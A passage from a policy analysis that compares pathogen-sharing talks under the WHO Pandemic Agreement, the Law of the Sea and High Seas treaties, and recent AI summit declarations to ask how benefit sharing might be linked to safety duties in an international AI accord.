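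The Montreal Protocol's clause excusing countries that did not receive promised help may be easier to copy in an AI agreement than its payments. The clause gave recipients a remedy that did not depend on a donor's goodwill, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's vaguer promise of peaceful technology. One country's extra CFCs did limited damage while members considered its case. Suspending limits on a frontier AI laboratory could be far more dangerous, so an AI agreement would have to restrict the clause to lesser duties, such as reporting and inspection costs, or to states with no frontier developer.

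## Does linkage delay the safety part? Pathogen sharing and the Pandemic Agreement

The Montreal Protocol's members agreed on limits in 1987 and added funding three years later. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) linked obligations to benefits much more tightly in the Pandemic Agreement. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, but decided that no government could sign it until they had finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. By early December 2026 the annex was still unfinished. The delay gives advocates of a narrow AI accord a strong argument against linkage, although WHO's members struck a similar bargain over influenza in 2011, and that one took effect.

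### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

Influenza viruses change so quickly that vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades national laboratories sent samples without payment to a WHO network, which supplied suitable strains to companies. Indonesia, one of the countries with the most human deaths from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its H5N1 samples around the beginning of 2007. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that Indonesians would have to buy it at commercial prices if they could get it at all. She claimed that countries have sovereign rights over viruses found on their territory.

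The refusal gave Indonesia leverage because other countries wanted its strains and could not easily get them elsewhere. It was also dangerous, since foreign scientists might have missed a strain that had begun to spread between people.

In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members take decisions, called for new rules. Four years later it adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework does not legally oblige governments to send samples. Its binding force comes from contracts with those who receive them:

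- Laboratories inside the WHO network accept a standard contract on handling samples and passing them on.
- Anyone outside the network, including a vaccine company, signs a second contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
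- Companies that use the network pay a yearly contribution, which together covers half of its running costs. That came to $28 million a year, most of it for laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in developing countries.

In return for sharing samples, countries benefit from the yearly contribution immediately, but from the vaccine commitments only once a pandemic starts. By the late 2010s WHO had contracts with more than a dozen manufacturers and expected them to yield roughly 400 million doses in a pandemic. At two doses per person, that would protect 200 million people, less than 3 per cent of the world's population.

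No influenza pandemic has begun since 2009, so nobody knows whether governments would let companies ship those doses abroad while their own citizens were waiting. The framework also covers physical samples but not genetic sequences, so a company that works from a published sequence can avoid signing. *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime* (Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham, 2026) lists the framework among earlier instruments that governments hailed as milestones but that showed the limits of what states would carry out.

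The talks took four years, and the 2009 influenza pandemic began and ended in that time. But linkage did not cause the gap in Indonesian samples, because Indonesia had already stopped sending them when the talks began. The framework was a way of getting its cooperation back, and refusing to discuss vaccines would not have given negotiators a quicker route to the samples.

### What each side would owe under the Pandemic Agreement

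The new Pandemic Agreement extends this trade beyond influenza. Poorer countries came to the talks remembering how few vaccines had reached them in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. The core of the agreement is the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system, and Article 12 puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing".

Countries would share samples of pathogens with pandemic potential, along with their genetic sequences. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), governments broadly agree on four steps. A country that detects a pathogen would identify it and assess the risk, notify WHO, make the samples and sequences available through authorised bodies, and attach a permanent identifier to them. Governments do not agree on whether any of these steps should be legally required.

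In return, each participating manufacturer would sign a contract with WHO and, during a pandemic, give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as the company made them, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* describes half of that as an allocation to WHO and the other half as supplies at "affordable prices". WHO would distribute the products according to public health need. For a lesser emergency, the agreement requires contracts to include options for access but sets no percentage.

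If participating companies made 10 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would get 2 billion, but it would get only 1 billion if companies making half of those doses had declined to participate. The system's value to poor countries therefore depends on how many manufacturers have a reason to sign.

The percentage was a key request of developing countries (Geneva Graduate Institute, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, 2025), and they secured it in the main text, but negotiators left the working details to the annex. Under the World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution, the agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts that annex, and then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, call the arrangement "an uncommon feature in international law".

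This rule is a stronger link than conditional entry into force, which would let states sign and ratify while they waited. It assures developing countries that rich countries cannot bring the rest of the agreement into force and then lose interest in the annex. But any government unhappy with the annex can hold up everything else.

### How bargaining weakened the prevention rules

Linkage also affected what the safety provisions require. The EU wanted detailed prevention duties, including surveillance of animals, people and the environment together, an approach known as One Health. Most new infectious diseases come from animals, but the existing International Health Regulations mostly apply once an outbreak has reached people.

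Developing countries had their own reasons for opposing detailed prevention duties. Joint surveillance is expensive, and they saw no firm promise of help to pay for it. They feared that strict standards could hinder their food exports, and that governments might penalise Indigenous communities that eat wild animals. Late in the talks, they also used prevention as a bargaining chip to get better terms on benefit sharing, because prevention was the main priority of many rich countries. The EU responded by demanding that if benefit sharing got its own annex, prevention should get similar treatment. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues think that was probably unnecessary in practice.

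The final articles on prevention are much weaker than the EU proposed. Linkage explains only part of this, because a separate prevention treaty would have met the same objections about cost and trade. But linkage gave countries a reason to withhold concessions they might otherwise have made.

The history also complicates the advice to simplify negotiations by removing issues. Early drafts contained many provisions meant to help poorer countries. As negotiators deleted or weakened them, benefit sharing became the last issue on which those countries could win anything substantial, and they became less willing to compromise on it. This fits Sebenius's point that removing issues can shrink the room for agreement. An AI negotiator who cuts every development clause but one may find that all the disputes are now about that clause.

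### The talks on the annex

The assembly gave a working group until May 2026 to finish the annex. Shashikant and de Vito (2025) reported in *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement* that in December 2025 a coalition of more than 80 countries, with about three quarters of the world's population, asked the group to negotiate standard contracts immediately rather than later. The coalition combined the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, a 33-member alliance that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, and submitted its own draft contracts.

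The working group missed its deadline. On 22 May 2026 the assembly extended the talks by a year and expressly told the group to develop legally binding contracts (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Geneva Telegram series). This made it harder to fall back on voluntary promises. In June the head of WHO and Brazil's president asked leaders to treat 17 July, the end of the next round, as "a deadline, not a milestone" (*Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations*, allAfrica 2026). The negotiators missed that date as well.

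The July round did produce two complete designs. The Africa Group proposed a *federated* model, and the EU a *hybrid* one. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes both in detail.

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| **Where pathogens and data are** | With countries or regional centres, linked by a central catalogue | In existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
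| **How a company uses sequences** | It registers, sends a query, and receives only the results of the analysis | It uses recognised databases, with different levels of access |
| **When it accepts obligations** | Before it gets access, by signing a contract with WHO | At points that depend on the type of user and the emergency |
| **Sharing outside the system** | The proposal calls federated access "the only route" | Countries may also share on terms they agree with others |
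| **Main objection** | It could slow research | Companies could avoid sharing benefits |

Both models include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, permanent identifiers for tracing samples, and binding contracts. Under the federated model, a manufacturer would donate 10 per cent of its products and sell another 10 per cent at cost. The Africa Group responds to the complaint about speed by citing a European system for human genomic data, which it says works similarly across 22 countries and answers queries in about five to 30 minutes. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that many African countries would need help to build anything comparable, and that the group asked for money and training for national laboratories.

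The deepest disagreement is over contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies, slow development and encourage scientists to bypass the system. Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, criticised a "transactional approach". Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for standard contracts. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied to Zampetti's phrase, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

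That round showed most directly how the benefits dispute delays a safety rule. Many developed countries wanted each government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that governments could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts and early benefits. The dispute over the 24-hour deadline reflects both real questions about risk and bargaining, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of each.

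The mood had improved by November. After two weeks of talks that ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits. But nine rounds had produced no agreement, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. WHO said its members had reaffirmed their commitment to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027.

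### What the delay has cost

Even if the agreement had opened for signature in May 2025, it would probably not be in force yet. WHO's tobacco convention, adopted in May 2003, took 21 months to enter into force and needed only 40 ratifications. But if the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the link will have delayed the start of ratification by two years, and any further extension would add to that.

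Long talks also lose the people who understand them. By September 2026 a co-chair and two vice-chairs had left, including Madeleine Heywood, a vice-chair who stepped back five years after the process began. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the main negotiations and returned in November to help lead the annex talks, had warned about this in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In the same discussion Ethiopia's former health minister, Lia Tadesse, recalled that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the main talks while African countries might send one or two. The Africa Group coped by pooling its expertise and speaking as a bloc, and smaller states could do the same in AI talks.

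The link has delayed a legal duty to share pathogens, along with the new prevention rules. The delay has done less harm than it might have because cooperation does not depend on the agreement. The International Health Regulations already require states to report serious outbreaks, and scientists kept publishing sequences in several databases during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks.

It is also unclear whether an unlinked agreement would have required countries to share pathogens. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* points out that scientists used to share samples relatively openly, and that unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines made many countries want firmer terms. Without the promise of benefits, those countries might have signed the prevention articles but refused to make sharing compulsory. There is good evidence that linkage slowed the agreement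 as a whole, but much weaker evidence that it slowed the rules on sharing pathogens, which might have been impossible to agree without it.

### Love's argument that the link gives weak leverage

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to medicines, wants poorer countries to get their share of vaccines but thinks the negotiators have chosen the wrong way to secure it. Love (2026) gives three reasons in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note for delegates at the September round.

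First, a company may not need the system to get samples. The duty to share pathogens with WHO doesn't stop countries from sharing them elsewhere, and many have already signed agreements to do so. COVID-19 spread so fast that laboratories in many countries soon had their own samples. A company that can get samples elsewhere has little reason to accept a contract that requires it to supply a fifth of its output on concessionary terms.

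Second, conditions on access can slow research. Scientists combine pathogen sequences with other data, such as clinical results, protein structures and wastewater measurements. If each sequence has its own permitted uses and researchers must record every transfer, pooling the data becomes difficult.

Third, the use of sequences is hard to trace, and AI is making it harder. A model that designs a vaccine candidate may have learned from millions of public sequences. Its parameters mix what it learned from all of them instead of storing each one separately, and developers later change those parameters with further training and laboratory results. Love argues that nobody can show that a particular sequence led to a particular product unless the model has memorised that sequence. A permanent identifier shows where a sequence came from, but not which products depended on it.

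A simple example shows how much the first point matters. Suppose a company can make 100 million doses at $3 each and sell them for $8, a profit of $500 million. If it signs, it donates 10 million doses and sells another 10 million at cost. It earns $400 million on the other 80 million and loses $30 million on the donated ones, so signing cuts its profit by $130 million, to $370 million. If the system is the only source of the pathogen, the company would lose its whole profit by refusing, so it signs. If the pathogen's genetic sequence appears in an open database a week later, and the delay costs the company only $40 million, it waits.

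Love would have each member state require any manufacturer that registers or sells a relevant pandemic product in its territory to show a binding agreement with WHO on access to that product, whether or not the manufacturer had ever used the system's samples. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen in question, so a drug that also treated another illness would remain on sale for that illness. WHO could still use access contracts, but the vaccine share would no longer depend on them.

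In the example, the company signs if the countries that enforce the rule would buy more than 26 per cent of its doses. Refusing would cost it $150 million if they would buy 30 per cent, which is enough to make it sign, but only $100 million if they would buy 20 per cent, which is not. The scheme therefore needs large markets to take part.

The calculation assumes the company cannot sell the rejected doses to anyone else. In a pandemic it probably could, because other governments would be short of vaccine. Punishing the company would also mean keeping an effective vaccine from patients, which few health ministers would do. Both problems shrink if companies have to sign before an emergency, when supply is not yet scarce and a refusal hurts nobody immediately. Love accepts that governments can ignore the obligation, as they could under any version of the system. He says opposition comes from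 countries that do not want to enforce the allocations or do not expect others to.

### The case for keeping benefits tied to access

Supporters of the link reply that Love underrates what the system offers companies. In November Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, answered the claim that manufacturers can get sequences anyway. "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", its delegate said (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). In the example, a company would sign if fast and legally secure access were worth more than $130 million to it. In a race to produce the first vaccine, getting access a week sooner might well be worth that much.

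Whether a country can withhold samples depends on the pathogen. In 2007 the H5N1 strains that interested vaccine makers were in only a few countries, so Indonesia could withhold its own, but no country could have withheld the COVID-19 virus for long. Access contracts are therefore strongest at the start of an outbreak, when the virus is still in one place, which is also when a delay over terms would do the most harm.

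Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the annex cannot fairly bind states to share pathogens while letting companies opt out of sharing benefits. The medical charity MSF (2026) also supports benefits in exchange for access. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, objects that the hybrid model would let databases offer anonymous access, so WHO could not find out who owed anything. She thinks it breaches Article 12.

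The strongest consideration is control, and Love's proposal does not remove it. A developing country decides whether to send a sample, but it does not control whether a European or American regulator refuses a vaccine whose maker has no contract, and the United States has announced its withdrawal from WHO. If the regulators fail to act, the developing country has already shared its pathogen and can't take it back. In the earlier three-state example, the access contract gives G, the developing country, its benefit at the moment G delivers, while market conditions leave G relying on a promise by F.

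The two mechanisms can work together, and Love's text allows for that. Access contracts would cover companies that need the pathogen early, and conditions on sale would cover those that got it elsewhere. This compromise would suit developing countries better than the hybrid model alone, but rich countries would have to enforce conditions against their own drug companies, which is a large part of what these governments have resisted for four years.

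### What would stand for the pathogen in an AI agreement

An AI agreement might copy four parts of the pandemic system: a resource that outside states hold, a duty to share it, a contract with whoever uses it, and a reserved share of the product.

| Pandemic system | Closest equivalent for AI | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen sample | Evidence of an incident, such as records from a network that an AI agent attacked | The developer usually has its own record of what the agent did |
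| A genetic sequence | National data that companies use to train models | Companies can often use other data, and nobody can trace the effect of one dataset |
| A duty to notify WHO | A duty to report AI incidents | It falls mainly on companies in frontier states |
| A manufacturer's contract with WHO | A developer's contract with an international AI agency | The developer needs little from such an agency |
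| 20 per cent of vaccine production | A reserved share of computing power or defensive tools in an emergency | No body has the power to declare an AI emergency |

The most important difference is who performs the safety duty. Under the Pandemic Agreement, the countries that want vaccines are often the ones with the pathogen, so they can withhold what makes others safer. Under an AI accord, the main safety duties would fall on developers in the United States and China. Outside states can withhold other things from an AI bargain, such as minerals or access to their markets, but not the safety measure itself. Kenya, for example, cannot withhold a limit on American training runs.

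The delay in the pandemic case is less of a worry for an AI accord between the two frontier states, because outside states could not hold up an accord that doesn't need their signatures. It becomes more of a worry if negotiators choose a forum that decides by consensus, or write a rule that no one may sign until a benefits annex is ready, since either would give outside states a power to block that they otherwise lack. Advocates of a single bargain may want outside states to have that power, since it is hard to see what else would make frontier states share benefits.

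A similar delay to an AI accord would also do more harm. Health officials can use the International Health Regulations while the annex is unfinished, but there are no binding international rules on catastrophic AI risk. The Pandemic Agreement's link also has no expiry date, and the assembly has already moved the deadline for the annex once.

Love's point about tracing applies almost unchanged to AI, and it is relevant to the South Centre's demand that developing countries control how others mine their data. A government that wanted payment whenever a company trained a model on its health records would have to show that the records had affected the model. As with the vaccine candidate, this is nearly impossible unless the model repeats the records. The government could instead charge for the records before handing them over, but this works only if companies cannot get the same data or a substitute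 elsewhere.

Conditions on sale look more promising. Countries could require any company selling frontier AI services in their markets to have a contract with an international agency, agreeing to follow the safety limits and reserve some capacity for poorer members. Waslekar's team already proposes that importing countries set safety conditions this way, and Love's version would add benefits. The threat of losing a market might be more believable for AI than for vaccines. A vaccine maker in a pandemic can sell its rejected doses elsewhere, but an AI company with spare computing power cannot make up for a lost market, because its other customers can already buy as much as they want. If chips were scarce, the AI company could also sell elsewhere and ignore the threat.

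The reserved share is the hardest part to apply to AI. A vaccine given to one country also slows the disease in others, so the benefit serves the same purpose as the duty to share pathogens. Some AI benefits work the same way, such as tools that find and repair software flaws during a wave of attacks. General access to a powerful model may not, because users could attack with it as well as defend. If an AI agreement copies the 20 per cent rule, reserving defensive help would be safer than reserving unrestricted access.

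Agreeing early on a headline figure would settle less than negotiators might hope. WHO's members fixed the 20 per cent in May 2025 and have argued since about who has to sign, at what stage, and what happens to companies that never do. An AI agreement that promised "10 per cent of computing capacity" would raise the same questions, as well as whether a company could meet its share with old, unwanted chips.

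## Do wide packages lose powerful states? The Law of the Sea and the AI summits

Most of the governments that disagree over the Pandemic Agreement's annex are still negotiating, but a wide package can drive a powerful state away altogether. The best-known case is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States refused to sign in 1982 and has never joined.

### One treaty for the whole ocean

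Governments had first tried to settle the law of the sea in smaller pieces. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree how far territorial waters extend, even though the 1960 conference had only that question and fishing limits to discuss. The 1958 conference did adopt conventions on other matters, but most newly independent states never ratified them, according to *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a 2008 note by Treves, a judge of the tribunal that hears disputes under the treaty. Those states cared at least as much about fish and minerals as about free navigation, which was the maritime powers' priority.

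A third conference, which opened in 1973, therefore took on every subject at once. It worked by consensus and voted only as a last resort. The United Nations (2014) recounts that members agreed to treat the whole text as a package deal, partly because they saw the ocean's problems as connected. The talks took nine years because countries' interests cut across the usual diplomatic blocs. Landlocked countries, for example, wanted different things from countries with long coasts.

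The central trade was between coastal control and freedom of movement. Coastal states got a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of up to 200 miles, in which they control fishing and drilling. Other countries kept the right to sail and fly through the economic zones, and ships and aircraft got a right of passage through international straits.

The package also covered mining on the deep seabed, beyond any country's zone. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, had drawn attention to the nodules there, which contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and proposed that they belong to humanity in common. Only a few industrialised countries had the technology to collect them. The convention created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would work alongside private and state ventures, as Multinational Monitor (1982) reported.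 Mining companies would have to supply their technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent elsewhere. A ceiling tied to world demand for nickel would limit production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

### Why the United States refused

On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Ronald Reagan had taken office the year before and reopened a position that three earlier presidents had negotiated. In July he announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted the parts on navigation and most of the rest as serving American interests, and objected only to seabed mining.

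Reagan conceded that demand for the minerals did not yet justify commercial mining, and that nobody knew when it would. His government was protecting the option to mine later and resisting a precedent. In a letter to a newspaper that month, Doug Bandow, who had been a deputy US representative at the talks, warned that the treaty would affect other economic negotiations because it "institutionalizes international income redistribution" (Bandow 1982).

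The vote made the treaty look stronger than it was. The 21 states that opposed it or abstained had 14 per cent of the votes cast but, by Reagan's count, more than 60 per cent of the world's output. They also paid more than 60 per cent of the UN's budget. Developing countries could outvote them but could not make them fund the Enterprise or share their seabed mining technology. France and Japan, which had this technology, voted in favour but did not ratify until 1996.

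The United States could also refuse without losing much, because the navigation rules, which were supposed to compensate it for accepting the mining regime, also benefited states that didn't join. Suppose the navigation rules were worth 5 to the United States and the mining regime was worth minus 3. If it had to join to get the navigation rules, the package would be worth 2 and it should sign. But most states were going to follow those rules anyway, and Treves says there is now a presumption that they bind everybody as customary law, meaning law that arises from general practice. If the United States could enjoy navigation rights worth 4 without joining, refusing was better. In March 1983 Reagan announced that it would respect the convention's rules on navigation and claimed a 200-mile economic zone of its own.

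### The 1994 revision

The convention took 12 years to enter into force, largely because of the dispute over mining, according to the Policy Center for the New South. As entry into force approached, almost no Western industrialised state except Iceland had ratified it, so the Authority would have begun by regulating an industry whose companies all came from states outside the convention. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal consultations since 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that was formally about "implementation" but rewrote the mining regime and answered most of Reagan's objections.

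| Objection in 1982 | Original convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | A production ceiling | No ceiling |
| Mandatory transfer of private technology | Companies must supply the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | No such duty; the Enterprise relies on the open market and joint ventures |
| Too little influence over decisions | No seat reserved for the United States on the governing council | A seat for the largest economy, and a blocking power for groups of major consumers and investors |
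| Amendments could bind a state without its consent | A review conference could propose changes that bind all members once three-quarters ratify | Changes to the mining regime need consensus in the council |
| No assured access for future miners | The Authority has wide discretion | The council needs a two-thirds vote to reject an application that its experts recommend |

Governments also dropped their obligation to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. Developing countries kept the Authority and the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind. The industrialised countries then joined quickly: Germany and Australia in 1994; France, Japan and China in 1996; and Russia and the United Kingdom in 1997. The treaty now has about 170 parties, including the EU.

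The United States has still not joined the convention. President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement and sent the convention to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the vote. In 2012, 34 senators, just enough to block it, declared their opposition. In the numerical example, reducing the loss from the mining regime from 3 to 0.5 makes membership worth 4.5, compared with 4 outside, a gain so small that few politicians would fight for it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under an American law, without the Authority's approval.

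States without the technology therefore won terms that the states with it would not accept, and 12 years later they gave up most of them. Advanced AI is a more extreme case because the United States and China dominate the computing power behind it but would have two votes among the UN's 193 members. A conference could easily adopt a treaty that both reject. In July 2026 the South Centre asked for mandatory technology transfer, which is close to what Reagan refused and the 1994 agreement removed.

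Two features of the case count against a simple preference for narrow treaties. The 1960 conference had a short agenda and failed, while the wide package settled the breadth of the territorial sea. The component that drove away the United States was added to a trade that already worked, much as rules on present harms drove out the frontier state F in the earlier numerical example. Some of Reagan's objections would also apply to an accord on catastrophic risk alone. He would not accept amendments that took effect without American approval, and an AI accord would raise the same problem if an international body could lower its compute threshold.

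### Three summits and three texts

The closing texts of the AI summits held since 2023 provide a rough modern test of whether wide packages lose powerful states. The UK invited about 30 countries to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss risks from the most capable systems. France widened the agenda in February 2025 and drew participants from more than 100 countries to Paris. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on development and the spread of AI.

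| | Bletchley (2023) | Paris (2025) | New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries that endorsed the text** | 28 | 58 | 90 |
| **African countries among them** | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| **Other endorsers** | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| **United States** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **China** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

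The Bletchley figures are as of the day of the declaration, from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the following year. For Paris, the table uses the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), which has 60 signatories, although CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* counts 61.

Press reports also differ on how many endorsed the New Delhi declaration, because endorsements kept arriving. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 names, 90 of them countries.

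*Bletchley.* The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again. They did not promise to limit anything. The text also welcomes help for developing countries to build AI capacity, so even the narrowest of the three texts covered more than risk.

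The Paris summit's priorities covered access, open markets, jobs, the environment and international governance. Signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Global Dialogue. On safety, they mostly commended the earlier summits.

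At the New Delhi summit, governments took note of several voluntary frameworks, including a charter on wider access to AI resources, a shared collection of tools for trusted AI, and principles for retraining workers. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "human rights" or "United Nations".

### What the refusals in Paris show

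The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had different complaints. A British spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal enough with harder questions of national security, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The UK thus objected that the text said too little about the subject of the Bletchley summit. This partly supports the case for a narrow accord, since a crowded agenda can leave little room for safety, but the UK was not refusing because of the burden of extra obligations.

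The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS cites reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, cites a Times report that Washington had asked for a statement with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If that report is right, the United States objected to mentioning existential risk, the central subject of a narrow accord, as well as to the added topics.

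Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the opposite lesson for future summits. He argued that combining extreme risks with economic growth and social harms would blur all of them, and that American support "should be more easily achieved with a narrower focus", because rules for a few advanced models would not burden the rest of the economy. Later events fit the first half of his argument better than the second. In New Delhi, safety did disappear into a much wider agenda of seven themes, from energy efficiency to scientific research, but the United States signed. The United States was missing from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which had the narrow focus he recommended.

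The number of subjects a text covers therefore predicts poorly whether the United States will join it. The United States signed a narrow text in 2023 and a wide one in 2026, and it stayed out of a wide text in 2025 and a narrow one in 2026. The change of government explains more, since Joe Biden was president during Bletchley and the other three texts date from Donald Trump's second term. In that term, the United States accepted the text that placed no demands on frontier developers and mentioned no international institution that might impose them.

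Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, repeated his government's rejection of global governance in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) and complained that the UN Global Dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear. He also offered developing countries loans and grants through four US agencies and a new World Bank fund, along with volunteers to help them use American systems. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules.

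His offer is a problem for advocates of a single bargain, because the leading frontier state was offering access to promote its exports, with no limits attached. A government that can finance an American data centre this way has less reason to sign a safety treaty to get the same thing.

The summits are weak evidence about treaties. None of the texts is binding, so signing committed a government to little and refusing was mostly a signal. The hosts also influenced how many states signed. Bletchley had few African signatories because the UK invited few African governments, and the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit of May 2024 had only 11 signatories, mostly Western. The rise from 3 African countries to 12 fits the idea that a development agenda attracts outside states, but open invitations would have produced some of that rise. Even so, 42 of Africa's 54 countries did not endorse the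 New Delhi text, including Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris.

### A package that most powerful states accepted

The High Seas Treaty is the best recent counterexample to the claim that packages with benefit sharing lose powerful states. The treaty, an agreement under the Law of the Sea convention, protects marine life beyond national waters. In 2011 governments decided to negotiate four subjects "together and as a whole": marine genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and capacity-building with technology transfer. They adopted the treaty in June 2023. It passed the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

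More than 80 parties had joined by then. They included the EU, France, Japan and China, which have the laboratories and companies to exploit marine genetic material and so would have to share the benefits. The United States, which signed in 2023, and India had not ratified when the treaty took effect. The United Kingdom was still completing its legislation, and Russia had not signed.

Negotiators asked the technologically advanced states for much less than their predecessors had in 1982. Developed members pay into a fund each year at half the rate of their contributions to the treaty's ordinary budget, so the cost is modest and predictable. Technology is transferred on terms that both sides agree, so a company can refuse. The treaty creates no international company and sets no ceiling on research. The benefit-sharing rules also exempt fishing and military activities, and powerful states would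 probably have walked out if they had not. Governments left the members' conference to decide the most contentious question, how much users should pay when they sell products based on marine genes. The conference must first meet within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

The High Seas Treaty may therefore have kept its powerful members partly by postponing the dispute that could lose them, as the Pandemic Agreement's negotiators tried to do with their annex. Unlike that agreement, it could enter into force before the dispute was settled, with a first payment already fixed in the text. Drafters of an AI package could copy that arrangement more easily than the treaty's exemptions. Exempting military activities matters little when the subject is sponges and bacteria, but an AI accord that left out military models would miss some of the systems that most worry its supporters.

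The absence of the United States from both ocean treaties is weaker evidence about the effect of benefit sharing than it seems. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol and pays into its fund, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers one subject and has no development fund. Any binding AI treaty, narrow or wide, would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, unless a president found another legal form for it. Negotiators could trim a package to suit one administration and still fail to win Senate approval, as happened after governments rewrote the seabed rules in 1994.

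## Are promises of shared benefits believed? Nuclear, trade and climate bargains

A powerful state that signs a package may still fail to deliver its side. Most of that risk falls on outside states, because their limits would begin when the accord took effect, while help from frontier states would arrive over many years. Each payment would also need approval from ministers and legislators who may have had no part in the deal.

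Even a small yearly risk that promised benefits will be cancelled adds up. In the three-state example, the developing country G gave up 2 by joining and expected access worth 4. Suppose the access comes in eight yearly instalments of 0.5, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new government cancels whatever remains. The instalments are then worth about 2.6 on average, so G still gains by joining. If the chance is 20 per cent, they are worth only about 1.7, and G does better to refuse. A government can therefore turn down an offer from negotiators it trusts because it does not trust their successors.

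Four earlier promises show how this has worked in practice.

| Promise | What the other side accepted | What it expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | No nuclear weapons, with inspections | Peaceful nuclear technology, and talks on disarmament | Technology kept on a small scale; disarmament vague |
| Uruguay Round of trade talks (1994) | Patent rules and other new obligations | Better access for textiles and farm goods | Textiles kept after ten years; farm access vague |
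| Copenhagen climate pledge (2009) | Plans to curb emissions, and reports on them | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Two years late, by a disputed count |
| COVID-19 vaccine pledges (2020–21) | Nothing specific | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | Late |

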